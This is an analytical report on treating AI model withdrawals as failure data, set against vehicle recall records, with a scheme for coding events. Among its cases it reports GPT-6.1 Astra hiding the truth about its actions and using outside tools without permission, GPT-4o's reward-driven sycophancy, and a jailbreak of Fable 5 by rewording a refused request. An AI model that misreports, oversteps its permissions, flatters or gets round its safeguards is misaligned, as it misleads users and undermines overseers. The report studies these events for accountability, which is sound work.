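# AI model withdrawals as a dataset for studying failures

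## What AI withdrawals and product recalls record

An AI withdrawal is the removal of an AI model, version or feature that people could already use. A company may undo an update that made its chatbot behave badly, take a new product offline, or switch off one function while engineers repair it. Recalls of cars, food and toys are comparable, and government regulators keep public records of them that researchers have used for decades. For *What Is (and Isn’t) a Product Recall?* (2024), Astvansh, Antia and Tellis collected 410 academic manuscripts on recalls from 12 disciplines.

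AI withdrawals are less well documented than product recalls. The record is typically a company blog post and some press coverage. Whether a list of withdrawals could serve the same purpose as recall records depends on what companies record when something goes wrong, and on whether anyone requires them to record it.

### A chatbot update and a flooded road

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item citing Bloomberg, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, which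 ChatGPT supplied.

OpenAI trains such updates by fine-tuning a pre-trained model on good responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers to prompts and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, the company combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made this worse because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

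None of the checks before launch stopped the update. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, generally looked good, as did A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update on the strength of the evaluations and A/B tests.

Staff watched early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

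Most of this detail comes from the second of OpenAI's two posts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April and dated the update only to "last week". It attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. It mentioned ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users but not how many people were affected. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, had called that post "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was delighted with the second post, published on 2 May, and compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails. In that second post, OpenAI also conceded that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had not included enough information.

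A year later, on 20 April 2026, an empty car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car, but kept driving. Waymo gave this account in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, which published it as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). According to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, an unoccupied car, evidently the same one, entered a flooded lane in San Antonio in late April and ended up in a creek.

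Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive that same day. On 24 April its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 of the company's fifth- and sixth-generation automated driving systems. The filing describes an interim remedy, which kept cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, and states: "Waymo is developing the final remedy for this recall." NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) and, under the heading "Remedy Not Supplied", demanded an amended report.

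Despite the interim remedy, another empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck during storms on 20 May. Waymo uses flood alerts from the National Weather Service to guide its plans, but TTNews reports that this car reached the water before the agency had issued any. The next day Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been without service since late April, which made five cities, and by 25 May Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported six. On 18 November, Waymo stopped its service around San Francisco because of heavy rain and local flooding, as CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports.

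The first repairs to OpenAI's chatbot and Waymo's taxis were much alike. Both companies ran the software themselves and changed it centrally, within about a day of starting, without customers having to do anything. Waymo didn't have to write to the cars' owners because it owned all the cars itself. The main difference is that Waymo was legally required to report its defect to a regulator, because an automated driving system counts as motor-vehicle equipment, while OpenAI wrote its two posts voluntarily.

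### The terms

Withdrawals include rollbacks, pulled releases and paused features. A rollback replaces a new version of a model or feature with the earlier one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A pulled release is a model or product that the company makes unavailable after launch without restoring an earlier version. Microsoft pulled its Twitter chatbot Tay in March 2016, within a day of launch, after it posted racist messages. A paused feature is a single function that the company switches off but says or implies it will restore, while the rest of the product stays available. On the day of the flood closures in May 2026, for example, Waymo also stopped its cars from using freeways in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami because of difficulties with construction zones. The cars kept running on ordinary streets, and Waymo expected freeway trips to resume "soon". The flood closures are harder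 to label because Waymo shut down its whole service, but only in some cities.

Retirement, by contrast, means that a company stops offering a model at the end of its planned or commercial life, whether or not the model had a defect. The usual example is an old version replaced by a scheduled successor.

A defect is a property of the model, the feature or the serving system (which runs the model and delivers its output) that makes it behave worse than its makers intended or than users could reasonably expect. Examples include GPT-4o's excessive agreeableness and the Waymo software's tendency to slow for deep water without stopping.

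A recall is a recorded action, usually under product-safety law, to remove or repair products that have a safety defect or do not comply with a rule. The Waymo flood recall counts as a recall even though no car went back to a workshop.

An incident is an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, which is an incident whatever investigators conclude about the cause. Incident trackers are public databases that collect and classify such events, mostly from news reports. They sometimes include near harm, meaning events that could readily have caused harm if something outside the system had not prevented it. The stranding in Atlanta is a fair example, since nobody was in the car. The OECD's *Waymo Suspends Driverless Car Services in Atlanta and Texas* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, covers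 the stranding and the closures that followed, and its machine-written summary mentions no injuries or property damage.

A defect can exist for years without causing an incident, and not every incident leads to a withdrawal. Astvansh and colleagues similarly distinguish a recall, which is a company's response to a problem, from the problem itself. They cite a 1996 episode in which Chrysler faced public alarm over a dangerous product but made no recall, and a 2013 Tesla recall that caused no public alarm. A list of withdrawals likewise records companies' actions, so using it to study defects requires inferring the fault from the response.

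### Inside a recall record

A US vehicle recall record begins with a report that the law requires. *49 C.F.R. PART 573* gives a manufacturer five working days to report any safety-related defect in its vehicles or equipment, or any breach of a federal vehicle safety standard, whether the company or the regulator found it. The rule is old, and companies have long disliked it. *FMVSR INTERPRETATION* (Carter, 1971), an NHTSA letter to the truck maker International Harvester, addresses a request to extend the deadline to fifteen days.

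The five working days run from the determination that a safety defect exists, not from the first accident or complaint. If the Waymo Safety Board's decision on Friday 24 April counts as the determination, the deadline fell on Friday 1 May. NHTSA's letter gives that date for Waymo's report, but the published filing has a submission date of 6 May. Waymo may have submitted a second version. A researcher measuring delay from these documents has to choose between the two dates.

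The description of the defect comes next. Waymo wrote that on higher-speed roads, the vehicle may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. It gave the risk as loss of vehicle control and left the form's space for the cause blank. The record therefore shows what the cars did but not why they drove into water that their software had detected.

The filing lists 3,791 affected vehicles, an estimated 100% of them defective. Copies of the same software share the same flaw, whereas a bad batch of bolts might affect only some of the cars a manufacturer recalls. Waymo could give an exact count because it knew which vehicles could operate without a driver and what software each one had.

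The production dates run from 17 March 2022 to 20 April 2026, which suggests that some of the affected systems may have carried the flaw for four years before the event that led to the recall. A short chronology then dates the event, the restrictions and the decision to recall. The end of the production range is somewhat doubtful. Waymo defined the recalled product as its driving system before the operational changes of 20 April, so on paper no system produced after that day is defective. But the Atlanta car drove into water a month later, after every affected vehicle had received those changes.

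The remedy field can change over time. Waymo's flood filing contained only the interim restrictions, so a researcher who downloaded it in May 2026 would have had an unfinished record. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, which concerns freeway construction zones, has a fuller entry. In it, Waymo describes software that recognises these zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. This recall and Waymo's pause of freeway trips involved the same repair, and the report records that trips began to resume on 25 June 2026, five weeks after the pause.

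The last measure is the completion rate, the share of affected units that the manufacturer has fixed. It comes from eight quarterly status reports followed by three annual ones, which let the regulator follow a recall for about five years. This suits cars whose owners have to book a visit to a dealer, but it fits a centrally run fleet less well. All of Waymo's affected vehicles had the interim remedy on the day of the San Antonio event, before there was a recall, and none could have had the final remedy at the time of filing because it did not yet exist.

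A completion rate of 100% also does not establish that the repair worked. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus could start moving again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company reported that all the affected cars had the updated software. On 6 November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update had solved the problem. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents reported to the agency had happened after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said the corrected software was fully in place.

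The GPT-4o rollback has no official record, but OpenAI's two posts contain some of the same information.

| Field | Waymo flood recall, 2026 | GPT-4o rollback, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal trigger | Safety defect, reportable within five working days | None; OpenAI published by choice |
| Defect description | Yes: may slow for a flooded lane without stopping | Yes: excessive flattery and agreement |
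| Cause | Blank | Yes: combined training changes, as an early assessment |
| Units affected | 3,791 | No; only ChatGPT's total weekly users |
| Dates | Yes, though the report date varies | Yes, but only in the second post |
| Remedy | Interim only at first filing | Yes: new system prompt, then the previous version |
| Completion rate | Follow-up reports to the regulator | Partly: a statement that GPT-4o traffic was back on the previous version |

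The rollback fares better in this comparison than one might expect. OpenAI disclosed far more than Waymo did about the cause, which is arguably the most valuable entry for someone who studies defects. But OpenAI filled in these fields by choice, and the row for dates would be nearly empty if it had stopped after its first post. The existing dates also need care, because OpenAI begins its second post by dating the update to 25 April and explains only further down that the rollout began on the 24th. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a July 2025 summary of the affair, gives the date as the 25th.

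The missing number of units is a more serious gap. The obvious unit in a car recall is the car, but for a chatbot one could count the people who used the faulty version, their conversations, or only the conversations in which the flattery made a difference, and these figures would be very different. OpenAI did not publish any of them. The figure of 500 million weekly users is for ChatGPT as a whole, and the posts don't show how many of those people used the updated model in the four or five days before it was withdrawn.

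### Recall records as data about defects

Two features of recall records, both visible in the Waymo filing, help researchers use them as data about defects. First, a manufacturer that identifies a safety defect must report it by law, so the absence of a recall is at least slight evidence that the manufacturer has not identified one. Second, manufacturers must use the regulator's own templates, with separate forms for vehicles and for equipment, under the section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Address for submitting required reports and other information*. This lets researchers compare the same field across thousands of recalls by different companies.

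The remaining reason is that manufacturers know roughly how many units they have made and which of them contain a given part or program. This gives the denominator needed to turn a count into a rate. Ten recalls is a much higher rate per car for a company with a few thousand cars on the road than for one with millions.

Even with these advantages, recall data don't include every defect. Most recalls start with a decision by the company. Astvansh and colleagues found that NHTSA had classified only 21% of the 25,450 recalls it supervised between 1966 and December 2021 as influenced by the regulator. They stress that firms choose whether and when to recall, and they criticise studies that treat the timing and size of a recall as outside the company's control. The five-day rule constrains that choice only once the company or the regulator has determined that a defect exists. A company that looks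 harder for faults may well report more of them, and one that is slow to decide that a defect exists will report it late.

Some recalls involve no danger. In 2017 Volkswagen recalled Jetta cars because the identification number marked on the body did not match the one on the plate near the windscreen. The mismatch broke a rule but put nobody at risk. Anyone who counts recalls to measure safety has to exclude such cases, and can do so because manufacturers have to describe the problem in the recall record.

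A search for the word "recall" will miss some repairs of dangerous products that went by another name. Astvansh and colleagues describe how Tesla in 2021 fixed a defect in its Autopilot driver-assistance feature over the internet without telling NHTSA or the cars' owners. NHTSA reminded the company that the law required it to notify the agency and start a recall. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has long argued that the term is outdated when nobody has to bring a car in. After the crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, Boeing issued a "service bulletin" and the Federal Aviation Administration a "directive", while the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called for a recall. Representatives of Canada's food inspection agency told the researchers that "recall" seems to be the trade's least favourite term because of its negative connotations.

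The three authors define a recall as an organisation's action, voluntary or required by law, intended to prevent the use of consumer goods that have a safety defect or do not comply with regulations. They take the term to cover physical goods but not services. A staff member of the US consumer-product regulator confirmed this to them and said the term also excludes aircraft and trains, because companies buy those. Under this definition, the GPT-4o rollback could not have been a recall, however dangerous the update, because ChatGPT is a service. Waymo's case is also an awkward fit, because its passengers buy rides and the company owns every car, yet NHTSA has a recall on file. The authors also list aircraft among the US recalls in the data sets they used, although the staff member said the term excludes them.

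Astvansh and colleagues found an average of four articles a year about recalls in the *Wall Street Journal*. NHTSA's total averages more than 450 vehicle recalls a year, not counting food, drugs or toys. Other newspapers cover other recalls, but a list compiled from the press would still be a small and unrepresentative selection. Researchers studying vehicle recalls can use the regulator's database instead, whereas lists of AI withdrawals rely on news reports and company announcements.

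In April 2025 OpenAI had no duty comparable to Waymo's and filled in no standard form, and outsiders had to guess how many people had used the faulty model. Anyone who builds or uses a list of AI withdrawals has to work out how much of the value of recall records remains under those conditions.

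## Deciding which events to count

US law defines what a carmaker has to report as a safety defect. Anyone compiling a list of AI withdrawals has to write an equivalent rule first, or the list will end up including anything that went badly. In November 2026 the newsletter AI Weekly published a list of 68 "AI rollbacks" that includes drone strikes on data centres, a hedge fund's losses, school bans, customers who changed supplier, and repeated entries for one company. Most of these give no information about defects in an AI system.

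### Five tests

A workable definition can consist of five questions that a coder answers in order. When an entry fails a question, the coder notes which one and moves on to the next entry.

1. Availability: could people outside the developer use the model, version or feature?
2. Removal: did that model, version or feature go out of service, for everyone or for a whole region or group of users?
3. Cause: was a defect the reason?
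4. Decision: did the supplier act by choice, or did an authority order it to?
5. Duplication: is the same event already on the list?

The availability test excludes a developer's own staff, who often use a model for weeks before the public does. It counts customers in a small trial as users, but withdrawals after such trials will rarely appear in a list, because a company that quietly tries a new version and drops it has little reason to announce it.

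An event counts as a removal if the product itself went out of service. A shop that switches off its own support chatbot has withdrawn a product, even if the chatbot ran on another company's model that is still on sale. A school district that bans ChatGPT has not withdrawn a product, because it never supplied ChatGPT and everyone else can still use it.

The decision test assigns every entry to one of two counts. The main count covers removals that a supplier chose. Removals that a government ordered are counted separately, because an order depends on politics and law as well as on the product.

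Applied to the AI Weekly list, the tests stop these entries at different points.

| Kind of entry | Where it stops | Cause to record |
|---|---|---|
| Drone strikes on data centres | Cause | Physical attack |
| A hedge fund's losses | Removal, unless a supplier switched off a system | Financial loss |
| School bans | Removal | An institution's policy |
| Customers changing supplier | Removal | A customer's choice |
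| OpenAI's pause of work on Astra, 7 August | Availability | Possible dangerous capability |
| Repeated entries for one company | Duplication, if they concern the same removal | As in the first entry |

The drone strikes pass the removal test, since a strike can take a service offline for all its users, but they should be excluded. Users can't reasonably expect a chatbot to survive a military attack, and if such outages were included, the count would partly measure wars. One could still argue that a service without a backup site has a defective serving system.

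The Astra entry shows why a coder should read beyond the headline. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out that the upcoming model had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to the machine-written summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), OpenAI paused the model's development altogether. In both accounts, no user lost access because the model had not been released.

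These examples do not give a total for the list. A total would require coding each of the 68 entries separately, because one kind of entry may appear once or a dozen times.

### The unit of count

The total also depends on what the compiler counts as one withdrawal. The candidates are the model, the version, the feature and the decision.

A count of withdrawn models would exclude OpenAI's April 2025 rollback, because OpenAI withdrew only the latest version of GPT-4o and the model stayed in use throughout. A count of withdrawn versions would include the rollback but exclude Waymo's freeway pause, which removed only a function.

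Waymo's closures in May 2026 show how much the total depends on the unit being counted. They count as one withdrawal if the unit is the product, because all of them involved the same driving system. They count as two if the unit is the defect Waymo was responding to, since one involved floods and the other construction zones. A compiler who enters each city separately gets ten, six for cities without service and four for cities without freeway trips.

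The most useful unit for studying defects is the decision to remove something because of a particular defect. Later extensions of a removal belong to the same entry, so Waymo's flood closures count as one withdrawal even though the company closed its service in San Antonio weeks before Atlanta. The entry can still list the models, versions and places affected, so that other researchers can count by a different unit.

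This rule needs a limit, or every later closure for flooding would be counted as part of the first. A sensible limit is to start a new entry when the supplier restores the service and then removes it again. To classify Waymo's storm closure around San Francisco in November 2026, a coder would also have to find out whether the company stopped because its software still handled floods badly or because no taxi, with or without a driver, should have been on the road that day.

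### Deployment corrections and the EU's definitions

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) groups the measures developers can take after releasing a model into five types, only some of which are withdrawals. O'Brien, Ee and Williams argued that testing before release will miss some dangers, so developers should prepare ways to restrict a model that is already in use. They borrowed this approach from cybersecurity, where companies plan their response to a break-in before it happens, and drew heavily on an earlier list of safety controls by Shevlane and colleagues (2023).

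| Type of correction | Examples | Is it a withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocking particular people or groups | No |
| Access frequency limits | Capping the number of prompts per hour | No |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filtering outputs; ending users' ability to fine-tune | Only if a whole function goes |
| Use case restrictions | Prohibiting high-stakes uses; cutting off web browsing | Only if a whole function goes |
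| Shutdown | Pulling a model from the market; destroying it | Yes, if it was available and had a defect |

The shutdown type includes the cases that most resemble product recalls. O'Brien and colleagues mention Tay, which Microsoft pulled after 16 hours, and Galactica, which Meta pulled after three days because it made things up. Their table has no separate row for rollbacks. The closest entry is full market removal, which can extend to earlier versions when it is unclear whether going back to one would solve the problem.

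Their typology was meant as a toolbox for companies, and a later paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), presents the measures as a spectrum that developers can combine. The typology therefore helps with the removal test but does little to identify the cause. A company may cap prompts because the model is faulty, because criminals are misusing a model that works as designed, or as a precaution before anything has happened.

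O'Brien and colleagues also limit their proposal to models that a developer serves through an interface it controls. A developer cannot take back copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) once people have downloaded them. A list can still include a company's decision to delete the download page, but the entry should note that copies remain in use.

Article 3 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines a recall as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after deployers have received it. It defines a withdrawal as any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Most events that pass the five tests are therefore closer to the EU's recalls than to its withdrawals, and anyone who matches the words alone will miscode events. The Act's 2026 amendments did not change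 either definition.

Neither EU definition requires a defect, so read literally, switching off an old system for purely commercial reasons could count as a recall. Both definitions also concern AI systems, whereas the Act defines general-purpose AI models separately. When OpenAI replaced one version of GPT-4o with another, ChatGPT, the system people used, stayed online, and it is not obvious that anyone "disabled" it. The Act's term "deployer" also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it doesn't fit well when only private individuals use a product.

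A researcher who needs the legal categories can record them in a separate column. These categories are a poor substitute for the five tests because they were written to assign duties to companies and authorities, not to identify faults.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The hardest case of 2026 began at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, when Anthropic received a directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

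CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. The research firm Forrester offers an explanation in *Total Recall*: Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had been able to check its customers' citizenship. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

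On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). The models had been offline for about 19 days.

The Fable 5 case easily passes the availability and removal tests. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and then nobody could use it. The case counts as a pulled release because Anthropic did not replace it with an earlier version, and as one withdrawal even though it involved two models. For the decision test, the coder should record both that the government ordered a partial block and that Anthropic extended it to everyone.

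The cause is much less clear. According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security without giving specifics. The company believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, previously known software vulnerabilities. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

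Forrester, citing the security expert Katie Moussouris, describes the bypass as a request to "fix this code", made after the model had refused to review the same code for security issues. The bypass took several manual steps. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, also says the government's concern centred on Fable 5's safeguards, but its account relies on Anthropic's statement. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, instead says that Amazon reportedly gave the administration a report on a jailbreak that allowed access to Mythos 5, and that this raised concern in the White House about China's access to the model.

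This could reasonably be called a defect, because the safeguards were supposed to block certain cybersecurity work and someone found a way around them. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* that Anthropic also introduced a new classifier, a program that screens for attempts to exploit the model, as it gradually brought the models back. That addition suggests the original safeguards needed fixing.

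On the other side, Anthropic had said when it released Fable 5 that narrow jailbreaks were possible and that a broader one would probably appear eventually, so the model may have been behaving about as well as Anthropic had said it would. Anthropic may have had to add the new classifier to get the order lifted. The order barred people by nationality, which is an odd way to deal with a fault that an American user could exploit just as easily. That suggests the concern was who had access to a powerful model, and that the jailbreak was at most part of the reason.

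### Recording a disputed cause

A coder who has to enter one word in the "cause" column will end up siding with either Anthropic or the government. It is better to record each account in its own field, with its date, and the coder's judgement in a separate field.

| Field | Entry for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
| Reason in the order | National security, without specifics, according to the company |
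| Company's account | A narrow jailbreak that revealed nothing other models could not find |
| Other accounts | A jailbreak of Mythos 5, reported by Amazon, and concern about China (RANE) |
| Later evidence | A new classifier; access restored from 1 July |
| Coder's judgement | Disputed |

Later information should add to these fields and never overwrite them. A record of the GPT-4o rollback that kept only OpenAI's second post would hide how little the company had disclosed at first.

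The compiler can then publish one total with the disputed cases and one without. If a finding holds for only one total, readers will know that it depends on a judgement about cause. Companies' own explanations need to be treated as disputed even when nobody has challenged them, since a company has an interest in describing a fault as a business decision or blaming a regulator.

### Holds, closures and restrictions

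On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reports that in internal tests the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within the scope of its task and reporting what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model tried to hide the truth about its actions and used outside tools without asking permission.

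The event fails the availability test because the public never had the model, even though OpenAI described these defects more clearly than companies describe many real withdrawals. The news headlines don't show whether anyone was already using the model. Gangwar's headline describes it as cancelled and Ray's as shelved, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* suggests a delay.

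Counting only models withdrawn after release leaves out those whose defects were caught earlier. OpenAI found a problem with GPT-6.1 Astra and held it back, so the model is not on the list, but it would have been if the company had released it and pulled it a week later. A second list should cover models that developers held back before release, with the same fields for the defect and its cause. That list will have large gaps of its own, because companies can hold back a model without telling anyone.

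Similar model names can also make separate events look like duplicates. The model in the August entry was called simply Astra. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and held back GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra; OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. A program that removes duplicates by matching "OpenAI" and "Astra" would merge the August pause with the September decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, although the two had different causes.

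Closures for commercial reasons fail the cause test. If a company shuts down a video app because it costs more to run than it earns, the app may have worked as intended, and its closure is a retirement. Bad products also lose money, so a coder should treat the closure as a retirement unless a document or a credible report connects it to a specific defect, and should not infer a defect from poor reviews. The same product can also be withdrawn at one time and retired at another, so OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in 2025 counts as a withdrawal but its retirement of the model in 2026 does not.

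Restrictions that leave a product running fail the removal test. O'Brien and colleagues describe an invented company that lets its customers send more prompts per hour. Users build autonomous agents that depend on the higher limit, and some take part in a political destabilisation campaign. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers with safety-critical uses. The problem and the response are both serious, but the model stays in service with all its functions.

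Withdrawals are harder to distinguish from restrictions when a change removes only part of a function. One workable rule is to count a change as a withdrawal only if ordinary users can no longer get the function at all. Waymo's interim flood remedy was a restriction, because passengers could still travel on fast roads in better conditions. The freeway pause a month later removed the function entirely in four cities.

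This distinction also affects dates. The GPT-4o withdrawal began when OpenAI started restoring the previous version. The system-prompt change the night before was a repair, because the model stayed in use.

### A trial of the tests

Eleven entries, worded as they might appear in a news-based list, illustrate the whole procedure: the GPT-4o rollback, Tay, Galactica, Waymo's flood closures in five cities, the same closures reported as covering six cities, Waymo's freeway pause, its school-bus software recall, the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 takedown, the Astra pause in August, the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, and the retirement of GPT-4o.

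| Test | Entries that leave the main count | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Astra pause; GPT-6.1 Astra | 9 |
| Removal | School-bus recall | 8 |
| Cause | GPT-4o retirement | 7, one of them disputed |
| Decision | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to the separate count of ordered removals | 6 |
| Duplication | Second report of the flood closures | 5 |

The school-bus case does not count, although it was an official recall for a safety defect. Waymo's remedy was a software update, and its recall report does not describe taking the cars or any of their functions out of service. The definition requires a removal but not a recall.

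These eleven cases were chosen to exercise every test, so the fact that five qualify can't be used to estimate how many entries on other lists would. On a real list, the column showing which test each entry failed is often more informative than the final count. Many failures on the availability test suggest that the compiler collected stories about unreleased models, while many failures on the duplication test suggest that the compiler made a separate entry for each news article.

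### Measuring agreement between coders

Two careful people can apply the same tests and reach different answers, particularly about cause. The usual check is to have both classify the same entries separately and compare the results. The simplest measure is the percentage of entries on which they agree, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement.

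Suppose two coders have each judged whether a defect caused the removal in 50 entries. The numbers are invented.

| | Coder B: defect | Coder B: no defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: defect | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Coder A: no defect | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 |

They agree on 15 + 25 = 40 entries, so the observed agreement is 40/50, or 0.80. Each coder answered "defect" 40% of the time and "no defect" 60% of the time. If their answers had been unrelated, they would both have said "defect" in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of cases and both "no defect" in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.52. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

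κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over chance, which is less impressive than 80% sounds.

Kappa also depends on how common each answer is, which matters when few entries on a list qualify. Suppose the coders again agree on 40 of the 50 entries and disagree on 10, five in each direction, but only 3 of the shared answers are "defect" and 37 are "no defect". The observed agreement is still 0.80, but chance agreement rises to about 0.73, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will usually match. Kappa therefore falls to about 0.26. For this reason, a compiler should publish the full table alongside the kappa.

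Calculating kappa separately for each test also helps. Coders will probably agree more often on whether a model was available than on why a company removed it, and a single figure for the final decision would hide the difference. They should record their answers before discussing them, since agreement reached in conversation is weak evidence that the rules are clear. Even a high kappa does not show that the coders are right, because two coders who rely on the same misleading company statement will agree on the wrong cause.

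## How incident trackers code a withdrawal

Anyone compiling a list of withdrawals will probably start with the incident trackers, because their editors have already sorted thousands of news reports about AI systems that went wrong. But the editors organise those reports by harm, and a withdrawal usually comes after the harm. Each tracker has a different place to record withdrawals, or none.

### Reports, incidents and responses

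Editors at the AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, follow detailed rules in version 2 of Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), dated 1 October. In this database, a report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident ID is the editors' short summary of one harmful event, to which they attach all the reports about it. A response is a concrete action that someone took because of the incident, and editors can attach it later without changing what the incident covers.

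The guide lists six types of response, and withdrawals can fall under three of them.

| Response type | Some of the guide's examples | Withdrawals it could include |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Suspending a system, disabling a feature, removing content | Pulled releases and paused features |
| Correction | Updating a model, replacing a court filing | Possibly rollbacks |
| Investigation | Internal review, regulator's inquiry | None |
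| Accountability | Fine, recall, court order | Recalls that take a product out of use |
| Redress | Refund, compensation, apology | None |
| Governance change | New review controls, staff training | None |

Rollbacks do not appear among the examples. OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update could count as containment, because it took a faulty version out of use, or as correction, because it changed the model in use. Waymo's flood problem would involve several types of response. The city closures are containment, the recall is accountability, and a final software repair would be correction. Adding up these types would not give the number of withdrawals, especially since containment also includes deleting a post and correction includes a lawyer replacing a faulty brief.

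None of these actions creates a new incident if it is a later stage of an event that the database already covers. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If a regulator later investigates, the editors attach the regulator's notice to the existing incident. They do the same with a recall notice about known events, but if the notice reveals events that nobody had reported, those can become new incidents. The guide ranks recall reports among the best sources for establishing that something happened.

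The database can record a withdrawal as a response or as evidence, but doesn't give it its own incident ID. One withdrawal may be a response to a dozen incidents, and one incident may lead to two withdrawals, so the number of incident IDs can't be used as the number of withdrawals.

Searching incident titles does not reliably find withdrawals. Atherton and McGregor want titles that editors won't have to rewrite whenever a response or lawsuit develops, which favours describing the harm and leaving out what the company did next. The description, usually about 500 characters, may mention an important immediate response. Editors can add later developments in a note, but notes are optional. If a company pulls a product two months after the harm, the withdrawal may appear only in one of the attached news articles.

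### A change in what counts as a response

The database's maintainers introduced responses in December 2022 so that companies could report on themselves by filling in a form. Schwartz (2022), in *Introducing AI Incident Responses*, took the idea from computer security, where organisations share accounts of attacks so that others can prepare. The maintainers planned to praise companies that submitted a response.

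The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”*, which was still on the site in 2026, limits the term to a public, official response from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for the AI system. According to the page, such a response typically explains what happened, why it happened, and what the organisation has done or will do about it. One example is a report by the robot maker Knightscope after its K5 security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy in a Californian shopping centre in 2016. Another is Facebook's announcement that it had removed a network of accounts, some with AI-generated profile photos. The page does not describe either company as withdrawing an AI system.

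The older definition was about statements by one party, whereas the current one is about actions by anyone.

| What happens after an incident | Older definition | Guide of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
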